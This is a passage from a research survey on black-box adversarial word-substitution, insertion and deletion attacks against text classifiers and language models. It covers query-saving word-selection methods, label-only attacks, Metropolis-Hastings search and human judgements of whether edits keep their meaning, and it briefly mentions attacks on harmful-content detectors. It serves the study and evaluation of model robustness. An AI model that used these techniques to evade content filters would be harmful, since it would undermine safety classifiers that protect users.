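The more recent *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) reduces the number of queries needed to rank words by importance. To find the most important word, its method, Binary Select, removes each half of the text in turn, then repeats the process on the half whose removal lowers the score more, until one word is left. This takes about 2 log₂ n queries for a text of n words, or 16 for 256 words, instead of one per word. Binary Select also stores the scores, so finding the next word takes fewer queries.

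In tests on IMDB reviews, Binary Select needed 17 queries on average to find one word and 57 to find ten, compared with 231 for ranking every word. But for 583 of 1,000 reviews, its first ten words did not include the word that ranked highest when deleted by itself. Removing half a review removes each word's context along with the word, so the search can easily miss one influential word in an otherwise unimportant half.

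Ghosh and Rusert then ran the same attack with each selection method, using WordNet synonyms and changing at most 15 words. Their accuracy figures for BERT imply these success rates, in per cent, with the average number of queries in parentheses.

| Dataset | Importance ranking | Binary Select |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.6 (222) | 47.1 (150) |
| IMDB | 44.4 (317) | 28.5 (173) |
| AG's News | 37.1 (125) | 35.3 (127) |

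Binary Select saves queries on the longer texts but makes the attack weaker. It saves none on short news items, and it needs more queries than ranking when an attack has to change many words. For example, with no limit on changes, attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took 526 queries per IMDB review with Binary Select and 407 with ranking, at almost the same success rate.

Ghosh and Rusert also tested Binary Select with character substitutions against CANINE, a model that reads characters instead of tokens. With at most five changes per sentence, Binary Select averaged 31 queries, compared with 108 for ranking, but its success rate was 35%, compared with 44% for ranking. Without a limit on changes, the two methods used about the same number of queries, and ranking succeeded more often.

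*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) presents two methods that aim to reduce queries without lowering the attack's success rate. *Hybrid Select* divides the text into two or more parts and keeps dividing the most important one until it contains no more than 10% of the words, then tests those words individually. Another version starts by dividing the text into sentences. *Dynamic Select* chooses the number of parts based on the text's length, using a table built from validation data.

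They again used WordNet substitutes for every method and let the attacks change any number of words. The table gives success rates in per cent and, in parentheses, queries per successful attack. Both Hybrid rows use three parts.

| Selection | DistilBERT, IMDB | GPT-2, IMDB | Llama 3, IMDB | DistilBERT, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | 99 (425) | 90 (593) | 98 (430) | 73 (153) |
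| Binary | 98 (484) | 90 (652) | 98 (547) | 73 (153) |
| Hybrid | 98 (392) | 98 (475) | 100 (427) | 72 (138) |
| Hybrid, by sentence | 98 (362) | 98 (443) | 97 (454) | 73 (164) |
| Dynamic | 98 (456) | 98 (552) | 98 (497) | 72 (169) |
| Dynamic and Hybrid | 99 (395) | 69 (463) | 98 (415) | 72 (141) |

Belde and colleagues report savings of up to a quarter, measured against Binary Select, and give the drop from 484 to 362 queries as their example. Ordinary importance ranking needed 425 queries in that example, so Hybrid Select with the sentence step saves 15% over ranking. Against Llama 3, it needs slightly more queries than ranking. Hybrid Select without the sentence step is more consistent, with fewer queries than ranking in all four columns, though only three fewer against Llama 3.

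The GPT-2 results are hard to explain. Dynamic Select always chooses three parts for IMDB reviews of up to 600 words, so combining it with Hybrid Select should give nearly the same attack as the one in the Hybrid row, yet the success rates are 69% and 98%. The large improvement over importance ranking on GPT-2 may therefore be unreliable.

These experiments change only the order in which an attack visits the words. They show that an attack can often use fewer queries to rank words, but they don't test ways of combining or undoing edits.

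### Label-only attacks with equal query limits

Two comparisons from 2026 cover attacks that use only the predicted label. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight word-swap attacks with 100 queries per text. The paper's own attack looks for a small group of words that keeps the label the same when other words change. It tests a group by keeping those words, randomly changing others and checking how often the label stays the same. It adds words to the group one at a time, spends more queries on the most promising groups, and then replaces the words in the best one.

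PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews against BERT, while its rivals succeeded on 36.3% to 41.3%. It also led against most other victim models, including versions of the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The attacks had equal query limits but did not all search the same space of edits. At least one rival, VIWHard, takes its substitutes from a masked language model, whereas PivotAttack uses neighbours in the embedding space.

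PivotAttack also adjusts its limit on modified words to the number of queries left. With a fixed limit of 10%, its success rate on film reviews against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 47.2%, slightly below the 48.3% of the best competing attack, LimeAttack. When Liang and colleagues instead picked the group of words at random, the success rate was 46.0%, still higher than that of four of the seven competing attacks. The flexible limit therefore contributed about as much as the method of finding important words.

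Chen and colleagues compared seven label-only attacks under the same limits: 1,000 queries per text, at most 10% of words changed, and a similarity of at least 0.9. No ranking held across victim models. On SST2 sentences, HQA-Attack beat LimeAttack 43.8% to 31.6% against DistilBERT, but lost 18.5% to 47.2% against Qwen2.5 without task-specific training.

The attacks also succeeded on different texts, so running several in turn can help. Chen and colleagues chose three attacks to run in sequence. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text, and all three share the 1,000 queries. Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task, this sequence succeeded on 56.5% of Yahoo questions. The three attacks that had performed best individually in preliminary tests succeeded on 49.5% when run in sequence, because they tended to succeed on the same texts.

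Results from the two comparisons can't be combined, even though some researchers worked on both. TextHacker succeeded on 27.1% of SST2 sentences against DistilBERT with 100 queries in Liang and colleagues' tests, but on only 15.1% with 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' tests. More queries should not make an attack less successful, so Chen and colleagues probably set stricter limits on the edited texts.

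### Insertion, deletion and Metropolis-Hastings

The 2020 and 2021 benchmarks cover only word swaps. Neither includes Metropolis-Hastings search; Yoo and colleagues left out the 2019 attack because they couldn't replicate it. The later comparisons of selection methods and label-only attacks don't add insertion or deletion. These comparisons therefore don't show how the searches would rank if all three edits were allowed. The search space would be much larger, and the HowNet results suggest that the choice of search matters more when there are more texts to choose from.

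*SHARP* compared Metropolis-Hastings with beam search using insertions, deletions and substitutions, but not on text classifiers. The closest comparison on classifiers is by Guo and colleagues, who gave five label-only attacks the same number of queries. One of the five is their own sampler, which borrows from Metropolis-Hastings but only substitutes words. All five use the same random starting method, so they have the same success rate, and the comparison shows how close each gets to the original text. The table gives the percentage of words changed in attacks on BERT.

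| Dataset and queries | Sampler | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, 50 | 14.0 | 21.6 |
| Short film reviews, 150 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| IMDB, 400 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| IMDB, 1,000 | 3.7 | 8.8 |

The sampler's lead is largest when queries are scarce, and it is larger on long texts than on short ones. One likely reason is that the sampler accepts or rejects each proposal before querying the victim model, so rejected proposals use no queries. A greedy attack could use the same filter.

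The sampler also departs from the Metropolis-Hastings rule. It picks positions and synonyms at random, but calculates its correction factor from how similar the current and proposed texts are to the original, instead of from the probability of proposing each move. After finding a misclassified text, it restores original words where it can. Guo and colleagues removed each part of the attack's target distribution in turn, but always kept the random acceptance rule. Their results therefore show that the complete attack uses queries well, but not how much accepting worse texts contributes.

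## Whether Markov-chain searches escape local optima

Ni and colleagues credit the success of Fraud's Bargain Attack partly to its random search. They argue that most rival attacks follow a fixed ranking of the words and can get stuck in a local optimum, whereas a "stochastic mechanism helps skip the local optima". The Reversible Jump paper gives the same explanation almost word for word. Ni and colleagues also expect the acceptance rule in Fraud's Bargain Attack to bring results closer to the global optimum, the best text in the whole search space.

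Two properties of the algorithm best support the claim that Markov-chain searches escape local optima. First, the chain sometimes accepts a worse text, which is how the walk in the earlier example with edits A, B and C got past the point where greedy search stopped. Second, insertions and removals can turn any text into any other, so the chain can remove a badly chosen word or restore a deleted one. But neither property determines how long an escape takes or where the walk goes next.

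### Reaching every text, eventually

The one theorem in the Fraud's Bargain paper states that the process for proposing edits is aperiodic. Its proof instead establishes irreducibility, the ability to get from any text to any other. For any two texts, the proof inserts every word of the second into the first and then removes the first text's original words, and each of these edits has a probability above zero. The proof has a small flaw, because it adds the new words after the old ones, while the attack can insert a word only to the left of an existing one. Adding the new words in front of the old ones fixes this.

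The Reversible Jump Attack would be periodic if it accepted every jump, because each jump raises or lowers the number of changed words by exactly one. That number would alternate between even and odd, so the chain's probabilities would also alternate forever instead of settling. Any chance of staying in the same state breaks this pattern. Fraud's Bargain Attack stays in the same state whenever it rejects an edit or skips a removal, so its chain is aperiodic, for a simpler reason than the one in the proof.

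Together the two properties give a guarantee, provided that the weights of all texts add up to a finite number. Whatever the starting text, the probability of finding the walk at a given text approaches that text's share of the target distribution π. The usual measure of the remaining gap is the *total variation distance*,

d(t) = ½ Σ_x |P_t(x) − π(x)|,

where P_t(x) is the probability that the walk is at text x after t steps. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. The *mixing time* is the number of steps until d(t) falls below a chosen level, often one quarter.

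The guarantee doesn't limit the mixing time. Suppose a search is stuck on a 38-word news item and only one particular insertion can free it. Fraud's Bargain Attack chooses insertion with probability 0.2 and, if all positions are equally likely, the right place with probability 1/38. If k is 10, it picks a given word from the language model's top ten with probability of about 0.05. Each step therefore has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of proposing the needed insertion. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 200 proposals, and the Reversible Jump Attack ran for 1,000 iterations. An attack rarely depends on a single insertion, since many texts may fool the victim model. But a walk that needs thousands of steps to try one specific edit can't come close to its target distribution in 1,000 steps.

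Ni and colleagues' results on SST2 level off after about 100 iterations, which they take as a sign of convergence. But success rates also level off when an attack has already succeeded on nearly every text it can, or when the chain is stuck on the rest. The plateau is therefore a practical reason to stop early, but not evidence that the chain has reached its target distribution.

### Where a converged chain would end up

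Even if the chain had unlimited time to converge, convergence would help only if the target distribution put most of its weight on good adversarial texts, and the target of Fraud's Bargain Attack does not. It weights each text by R + λ · Sem, where Sem is the text's similarity to the original and R rises from 0 to a cap, 0.5 in a two-class task, as the victim model loses confidence in the correct label. The table gives the weights of three typical texts for three values of λ.

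| Text | R | Sem | Weight, λ = 0.1 | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 10.05 |
| Good attack | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.585 | 1.35 | 9.00 |
| Unrelated text with the wrong label | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 2.50 |

With λ at 1, the good attack has the highest weight, but only about twice that of the unrelated text, and unrelated texts are vastly more numerous. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 2.4 × 10^22 five-word texts. Suppose half of these get the wrong label and ten billion of those, a generous estimate, are good attacks. A converged chain would then spend less than two trillionths of its time at good attacks.

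Changing λ doesn't solve the problem. However large λ is, the good attack's weight is at most 4.25 times that of the unrelated text, where 4.25 is the ratio of their similarities. When λ is above 3, the unedited original has more weight than the good attack.

The attack also does not limit the length of its texts while it runs. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts by 30,000, and a long text with the wrong label still has a weight of about 0.5 or more. The sum of all the weights, which Ni and colleagues use as their normalising constant C, is therefore infinite. The acceptance rule can still be computed because C cancels, but the chain has no probability distribution to converge to. A maximum length would make the sum finite, but all except about one in 30,000 of the possible texts would then have that length.

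The walk itself tends to lengthen the text. If k is again 10 and all positions are equally likely, the chain proposes an insertion in 20% of iterations and an actual removal in 2%. For a word from the language model's top ten, the correction factor falls below 1 only if the model gives the word a probability above 10%, so the chain accepts most insertions. As long as each new word reduces similarity only slightly, the text grows by at least about one word every ten iterations. A 38-word news item would then exceed the 25% limit on modifications within about 100 iterations.

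A Metropolis-Hastings chain keeps moving between texts, and only the proportion of time it spends at each one converges. Ni and colleagues instead expect the chain to converge to a candidate that fools the victim model and keeps enough of the meaning. Their attack produces usable texts because it starts from the original, runs for a limited time and returns the least edited successful text it has visited. A longer run can't make that result worse, but it adds little once the chain has drifted far from the original.

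The small differences in weight make it easy for the chain to escape local optima. With λ at 1, every text that keeps a similarity of at least 0.5 has a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, so the weight ratio for a move between two such texts is never below one third. But such a lenient acceptance rule is hard to reconcile with the 60-point gain in success over accepting every edit. Perhaps λ was much smaller than 1 in the experiments, or the correction for asymmetric proposals caused many of the rejections.

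### The other two target distributions

The Reversible Jump Attack multiplies its two terms, weighting a text by (1 − F) · Sem, where F is the victim's probability for the correct label. If F is 0.5 for both misclassified texts in the table, the weights are 0.05 for the original, 0.425 for the good attack and 0.10 for the unrelated text. The original's much lower weight pushes the chain harder towards misclassification but also makes backtracking harder. From the good attack, the weight ratio for a return to the original is 12%, compared with 78% under the additive target.

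This attack only swaps words for listed substitutes, so its search space is finite and its target distribution exists. However, heavily changed texts far outnumber lightly changed ones. A 20-word text with five substitutes per word has 4,750 versions with two changed words and about 870 trillion with 17. Unless the target distribution's weight per text drops by a factor of more than 100 billion between the two, a converged chain would spend far more time at texts with 17 changes. Modification reduction can't prevent this if it follows the Metropolis-Hastings rule, because steps that each preserve a distribution also preserve it when run in sequence. It can reduce the number of edits only in a short run.

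Zhang and colleagues weight a text by LM(x) · C(ỹ|x), the language model's probability for the text times the victim's probability for a wrong label. The language model's probabilities for all texts sum to at most 1, so the weights have a finite sum even without a limit on length. But the formula ignores the original review, so for a given wrong label, a fully converged chain would produce the same distribution of reviews whatever text it started from. The attack avoids this by stopping at its first success.

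The target distribution also favours short sentences, because each additional word multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1. The correction for proposals offsets part of this effect. Suppose each of the 30 candidates for an insertion makes the sentence 100 times less probable and leaves the victim's score unchanged. Comparing only the weights of the current and proposed sentences would give an acceptance probability of 1%. But the acceptance rule uses the combined weight of all 30 longer sentences, which is 30/100 of the current weight, so the chain accepts 30% of insertions. If every word in the vocabulary were a candidate, the probabilities of the inserted word would add up to 1, and only a poor fit with the following words would lower the acceptance probability.

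In the same example, the chain would accept every removal of such a word, so it would still tend towards shorter texts. Few words in real sentences are so easy to remove. The attack builds on a 2018 sentence generator that accepted a smaller share of deletions than of insertions when it paraphrased.

### Temperature and annealing

A standard way to make a chain concentrate on the best texts is to raise the weights to a power. With a *temperature* T, the acceptance probability becomes

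α = min{1, [π(x′)/π(x)]^(1/T) · g(x|x′)/g(x′|x)}.

At T = 1 this is the ordinary rule. At a very high temperature the weights hardly matter. At a temperature near zero the chain almost never accepts a worse text, so it becomes a form of hill climbing.

In the five-word example with λ at 1, the temperature would have to be below about 0.024 for the ten billion good attacks to outweigh the unrelated texts. At that temperature, the chain accepts a text with 10% less weight only about 1% of the time, compared with 90% at T = 1. It would accept the step from A to AB in the three-edit example less than once in 2,000 attempts, compared with 83% of the time in that example. A temperature low enough to keep the chain near good attacks is therefore too low for the chain to escape local optima. A firm limit on the number of edits would work better, because it rules out unrelated texts and the temperature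 then only has to control the search.

*Simulated annealing* starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so the walk explores widely at first and settles later. In a finite search space, annealing finds the global optimum with a probability that approaches 1, but the standard proof requires the temperature to fall very slowly, in proportion to 1/log(1 + t) at step t. On that schedule, the temperature falls by only a factor of ten between the first step and the thousandth. Practical versions cool much faster and lose the guarantee.

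All three Metropolis-Hastings attacks keep the temperature fixed at 1. The hybrid search in *SHARP* is the closest to annealing among the attacks with insertion and deletion. It starts with mostly random sampling and shifts to beam search.

### What the reported evidence measures

Ni and colleagues measure convergence directly once, in a table of total variation distances on the Emotion dataset, and conclude that the full Reversible Jump Attack converges fastest.

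| Attack | BERT | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Faster genetic attack | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Metropolis-Hastings attack of 2019 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Particle swarm | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Reversible jump only | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Reversible jump with modification reduction | 0.89 | 1.01 |

Eight of the ten figures exceed 1, the maximum under the usual definition. Some authors leave out the factor of ½, which raises the maximum to 2. If Ni and colleagues did this, the distances under the usual definition would be about 0.45 to 0.70, and even the best chain would be far from its target distribution.

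Ni and colleagues also describe the quantity in the table as the distance between the proposal and target distributions, but the mixing time depends on the distance between the target and the chain's distribution after t steps. The table includes figures for the genetic and particle swarm attacks, which don't sample from a target distribution. An exact calculation would require the weights of every text in the search space, and the paper doesn't explain how the team obtained or estimated the distances. The table is therefore not usable evidence that any of these attacks converges.

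The remaining evidence consists of success rates. If randomness itself helped, other random attacks should benefit too. In the Fraud's Bargain experiments by Ni and colleagues, the faster genetic attack, which mutates and recombines texts at random, succeeded less often than the greedy attack PWWS against all eight victim models. This doesn't prove that greedy search is better, because the two attacks also use different substitutes and constraints, but the comparisons that Ni and colleagues cite in favour of random search have the same weakness.

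Neither the Fraud's Bargain paper nor the Reversible Jump paper includes the hill-climbing control described earlier. The closest test is the greedy version of Rewrite and Rollback, which did worse than the random version.

### Restarts, hybrid searches and sequences of attacks

An attacker can also deal with local optima by restarting the search. If one run succeeds on a text with probability 0.3, at least one of five independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, using up to five times as many queries. Restarts help only if the runs differ. A deterministic greedy attack would fail the same way each time, but random proposals, a random word order or a random starting text would vary the result.

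Label-only attacks suit restarts because most of them begin with a random misclassified text. According to *LimeAttack* (2023), this starting text limits both the success rate and the quality of the result, so its own attack starts from the original text. *HQA-Attack* says earlier label-only attacks are likely to fall into local optima because they rely on complex heuristics or unreliable gradient estimates.

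*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small amount of randomness after the start. The attack first restores every original word that it can without losing the misclassification. It then goes through the remaining substitutes in a random order that favours those furthest from the original words, and replaces them with closer ones. It repeats both steps and returns the text most similar to the original from all the rounds, so a poor order in one round need not determine the result.

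On short film reviews with BERT, this attack changed 10.6% of the words, compared with 13.3% for a genetic algorithm and 11.9% for TextHoaxer, which estimates gradients. All three started the same way and had the same success rate. A fairly simple local search with a random order can therefore change fewer words than a genetic algorithm, although the comparison doesn't show how much the random order contributed.

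*TextHacker* (2022) describes a *hybrid local search*, which alternates between two steps. Local search improves each text in a population until it approaches a local optimum. Recombination then mixes the texts and accepts the results even when they are no better, which moves the search to new places. The attack keeps a fixed number of the best texts for the next round. Like Metropolis-Hastings, this method can move through worse texts, but it does so at set points and without a target distribution or correction factor. *HyGloadAttack* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also combines optimisation methods in a label-only attack. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the problem of local optima.

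Chen and colleagues run several attacks in sequence. This works like restarting the search with a different attack each time, so if one attack gets stuck, the next does not start from the same point. Their method, OASIS, searches for a good sequence. Seven label-only attacks allow 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered sequences of three. Chen and colleagues scored sequences on 100 film-review texts by success rate and modification rate, and used a genetic algorithm to find the best compromises between the two. A population of 30 over ten generations involves up to 330 evaluations, counting the initial population. Testing all 210 sequences would take fewer evaluations than that maximum, though Chen and colleagues call testing every sequence impractical.

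The chosen sequence runs HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. With a total of 1,000 queries per text, it beat the best single attack in all 20 combinations of dataset and victim model. The median lead was 3.3 points, and the largest was 15.8. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which attack suits a victim model gains more from the sequence. Against Qwen2.5 without task-specific training, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 18.5% of SST-2 sentences, while the sequence succeeded on 48.7%.

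A badly chosen sequence of attacks can do worse than one of the attacks in it. When Chen and colleagues searched only for the highest success rate, they got a sequence that runs VIWHard before HQA-Attack. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, this sequence succeeded on 27.3% of Yahoo questions, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. Chen and colleagues say such sequences score low because they succeed only on easy texts. A more specific explanation is that VIWHard used up most of the shared queries before HQA-Attack could start. On SST-2, where texts average eight words compared with 151 on Yahoo, the same sequence reached 40.8%, close to the chosen sequence's 42.0%.

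These results are only weak evidence about local optima, because the seven attacks differ in the substitutes they use as well as in how they search. Running HQA-Attack from three random starts, with the same total budget of 1,000 queries, would show how much restarts alone can achieve. Chen and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Finding local optima by changing the seed

Escaping local optima is useful only if searches often get stuck in them. Repeating a search with different random seeds may show whether they do. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) attacked image classifiers by running one local search many times on each image, changing only the seed. The search picks a random pixel value, raises it slightly and keeps the change if the objective doesn't get worse. Once the classifier gives a wrong label,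 the search shrinks each change as far as it can without restoring the correct label.

Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima, because for many images the runs ended with different changes and different scores. They reason that if each image had a single optimum, every run would end with the same changes. They give the number of runs per image as 1,000 in some places and 100 in others.

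Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the first phase stops as soon as the image is misclassified. Runs that climb the same slope by different routes can cross the decision boundary at different points, none of which has to be a local optimum of the objective. Their comparison of optimisers is a more practical reason to think the search method matters for images. With the same images, objective and population size, success rates ranged from 26% to 61% in one setting. The method with the lowest rate, by their description, behaves like a greedy local search.

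Text allows a stricter version of the seed test, because an experimenter can check every possible one-word edit. For a 38-word news item with 30 candidate words per position, there are 1,140 substitutions, 1,170 insertions and 38 deletions, or 2,348 texts one edit away. If none of them scores higher, the current text is a local optimum. That is too many queries for a realistic attack, but a researcher who runs the victim model locally can easily make them.

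The experimenter would run hill climbing from the original text with, say, 100 seeds and let each run continue until it succeeds or this check confirms a local optimum. If some runs succeed on a text and others stop at a local optimum without succeeding, then local optima do trap the search on that text. If every run fails, the search space may contain no successful version, in which case no acceptance rule could help.

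### Changing only the acceptance rule

A decisive test would give every search the same edits, candidate words, constraints, scoring function and rule for choosing the final text, and would vary only how it accepts a proposal. At least four versions are worth comparing:

- hill climbing, which rejects every worse text;
- hill climbing with restarts from the original text;
- Metropolis-Hastings at a fixed temperature of 1;
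- simulated annealing, with a cooling schedule chosen on separate texts.

The limit should apply to queries, not iterations, because the rules use different numbers of queries per iteration. On a 38-word item, Fraud's Bargain Attack uses 39 queries per proposal, mostly to compute deletion scores, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows about 25 proposals. Hill climbing uses one query to judge each proposal and recomputes deletion scores only after accepting one. If it accepted one proposal in five, it could make about 110 proposals within the same limit.

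The test should use texts on which the searches sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. At success rates near 85%, a test on 1,000 texts could distinguish a difference of slightly over three percentage points from chance variation. Running each method several times with different seeds would show how much its results vary on the same text.

The results on texts with confirmed traps matter most. If Metropolis-Hastings beats plain hill climbing mainly on those texts, the likely reason is that it sometimes accepts worse texts. If hill climbing with restarts does equally well, an attacker can get the same benefit without a Markov chain. Running all four versions with substitution alone, then with insertion and deletion added, would also show whether the wider set of edits leaves fewer local optima.

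## Whether the edited text keeps its meaning

A success rate means little if the edits change the correct label along with the victim model's answer. In one SNLI example from the 2019 Metropolis-Hastings attack, the premise is that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the hypothesis, "a male has a device near his mouth", follows from it. The black-box attack changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his car", and the victim's answer changed from entailment to neutral. Neutral is correct, because the premise doesn't mention a car. The white-box attack produced "near his home", with the same result. The genetic word-swap attack produced "a masculine has a device near his mouth", which is poor English but still follows from the premise. All three were successes by the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, but only the genetic attack's text exposed a mistake.

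Deleting a single word can also change a text's meaning. For example, removing "not" from "I would not watch this film again" turns a negative review into a positive one.

A more useful figure is therefore

valid success = success rate × share of successful texts that keep their correct label.

An attack that succeeds on 95% of texts but preserves the label in only 60% of those cases has a valid success rate of 57%. An attack that succeeds on only 80% of texts but preserves the label in 90% of those cases has a higher valid success rate, 72%.

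### What the automatic measures register

Most papers check meaning and quality with some mix of four automatic measures, which respond differently to the three kinds of edit.

*Sentence-encoder similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the vectors a model produces for the original and edited texts. A substitution lowers the score if the new word changes the vector's direction. An insertion tends to score high because it keeps every original word, and so does deleting one short word from a long sentence.

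The *modification rate* counts one edit in all three cases, whether the word is "very" or "not".

*Perplexity* does not compare the edited text with the original. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]. Because this is an average, adding predictable words can improve the score by lowering it. If ten words each have a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Inserting an eleventh word with a probability of 1/2, without changing the other probabilities, lowers it to about 70, and deleting that word raises it back to 100. A substitution lowers perplexity if the new word is more predictable than the old one and the other probabilities stay the same.

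Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool rely mainly on hand-written rules. They catch substituted words in the wrong form, as in "a grates, lanky flick", and some deletions that leave a gap. Deleting a negation often leaves a grammatical sentence, so they can miss that change in meaning.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation, "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity", and with a true paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the scores also apply to an attack that deletes "not" from the negated sentence.

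| Change | Word edits | Modification rate | Similarity in nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting "not" | 1 | 12.5% | 0.93–0.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 3 | 43% | 0.82–0.95 |

Under a 25% limit on modifications, the text with the reversed meaning would pass and the paraphrase would not. Eight of the nine models also gave the reversed text a higher score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

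This example is worse than average. In a larger set of sentence pairs, when people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models scored the first sentence as more similar to its own negation than to the second sentence in about 23% of cases. But every negated sentence scored at least about 0.6 with every model. If the encoder in the Fraud's Bargain experiments behaves similarly, their threshold of 0.5 would not reject any negated sentences. Cao's results also show that thresholds don't carry over between encoders. Most models gave pairs on different topics scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave them scores between 0.6 and 1.

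Length makes the problem worse, because one word has less influence on the vector of a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a text about research grants that is more than 40 words long. Two versions that differ only in the words "very well" have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

### Attacking the similarity measure

A search constrained by a similarity model may exploit that model's mistakes instead of the victim's. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls the resulting texts second-order adversarial examples. In one, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The victim correctly changed its answer to contradiction, but the similarity score was 0.93, so an ordinary attack would have recorded a success.

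Morris attacked two similarity measures, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, by replacing three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score high. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and many other attacks use, resisted better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and victim model. Yoo et al. and Berger et al. used BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token, in their comparisons of search methods.

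However, at any given threshold, Morris found ordinary adversarial texts more than twice as often as antonym texts, so most successes of synonym attacks are probably real errors by the victim model. The experiment may understate the risk for attacks that delete words, since removing a negation takes one edit instead of three.

### Tightening the rules until readers agree

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had people compare the original and edited texts side by side and rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten judgements for each of 100 successful adversarial texts per combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the team's proposed minimum of 4. Asking about meaning rather than similarity matters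 because people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

The team then tightened TextFooler's rules until the average judge agreed that the edited text kept its meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between whole texts to 0.98, and used a grammar checker to reject edits that added errors. The table shows the results against BERT.

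| Dataset | Meaning score, before → after | Success (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1 → 14.8 |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit brought success on Yelp back up to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% when the sentence-similarity limit was removed and 5.8% when the grammar check was removed. The word-similarity limit has no direct equivalent for insertions or deletions because they provide no pair of words to compare. An attack that inserts, deletes and substitutes words could therefore follow the same rules and still have far more freedom than one that only substitutes them.

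These rules may also be stricter than necessary if an edit only has to preserve the correct label. "Great character interaction" and "Gargantuan character interaction" differ in meaning, but a reader could still take the second as praise.

### What readers notice and understand

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study across attacks. The researchers surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts. The texts, of at most 50 words, came from three sets of film and service reviews, and nine attacks from TextAttack produced the adversarial versions. Each participant first labelled five original and five adversarial texts, without seeing the other version of each, and said whether a computer had altered them. Participants later compared other adversarial texts with their originals. The table covers the original texts and seven of the attacks.

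| Text | Correct label (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |

Across all nine attacks, readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of adversarial texts and suspected 60.3% of having been altered. For BAE and CLARE, the share labelled correctly is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Readers gave about 210 labels per attack, so chance can't explain the 30-point gap between these two attacks and TextFooler.

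CLARE can insert and merge words, but the toolkit's version of BAE only replaces them, so insertion can't be the main reason for BAE's low score. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take their words from a masked language model, which proposes any word that fits the gap. In "The film was ___", "awful" fits as well as "wonderful". TextFooler and the faster genetic attack choose from near-synonyms, and readers nearly always gave their edited texts the original label.

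CLARE's texts also had the lowest rate of newly introduced grammatical errors, 16.4%, so grammatical quality is a poor guide to whether a text keeps its original label. Readers saw errors in 38.9% of adversarial texts, while the automatic checker, LanguageTool, found them in 17.7%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that readers may react differently to insertions and deletions, since their study focuses on replacement. They also sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so heavily edited texts are more common in the survey than in normal use. This probably made the texts look more suspicious, but the share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label.

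Asking readers only whether a text has been altered hides large differences in how suspicious texts seem. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, point out that readers may take "gaced" for a typo of "graced", but are unlikely to accept "usa childish comedies" for "american teen comedies". They collected graded suspiciousness ratings for four attacks and trained a model to predict them. An attack can use the predictions to produce less suspicious texts, though it might then exploit this model's mistakes too.

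### Language models as judges

Many newer papers still use the older measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks detectors of spam, toxicity and other harmful content, evaluates its texts by encoder similarity, perplexity and the number of added grammatical errors. Other papers ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing and compare its answers with human judgments.

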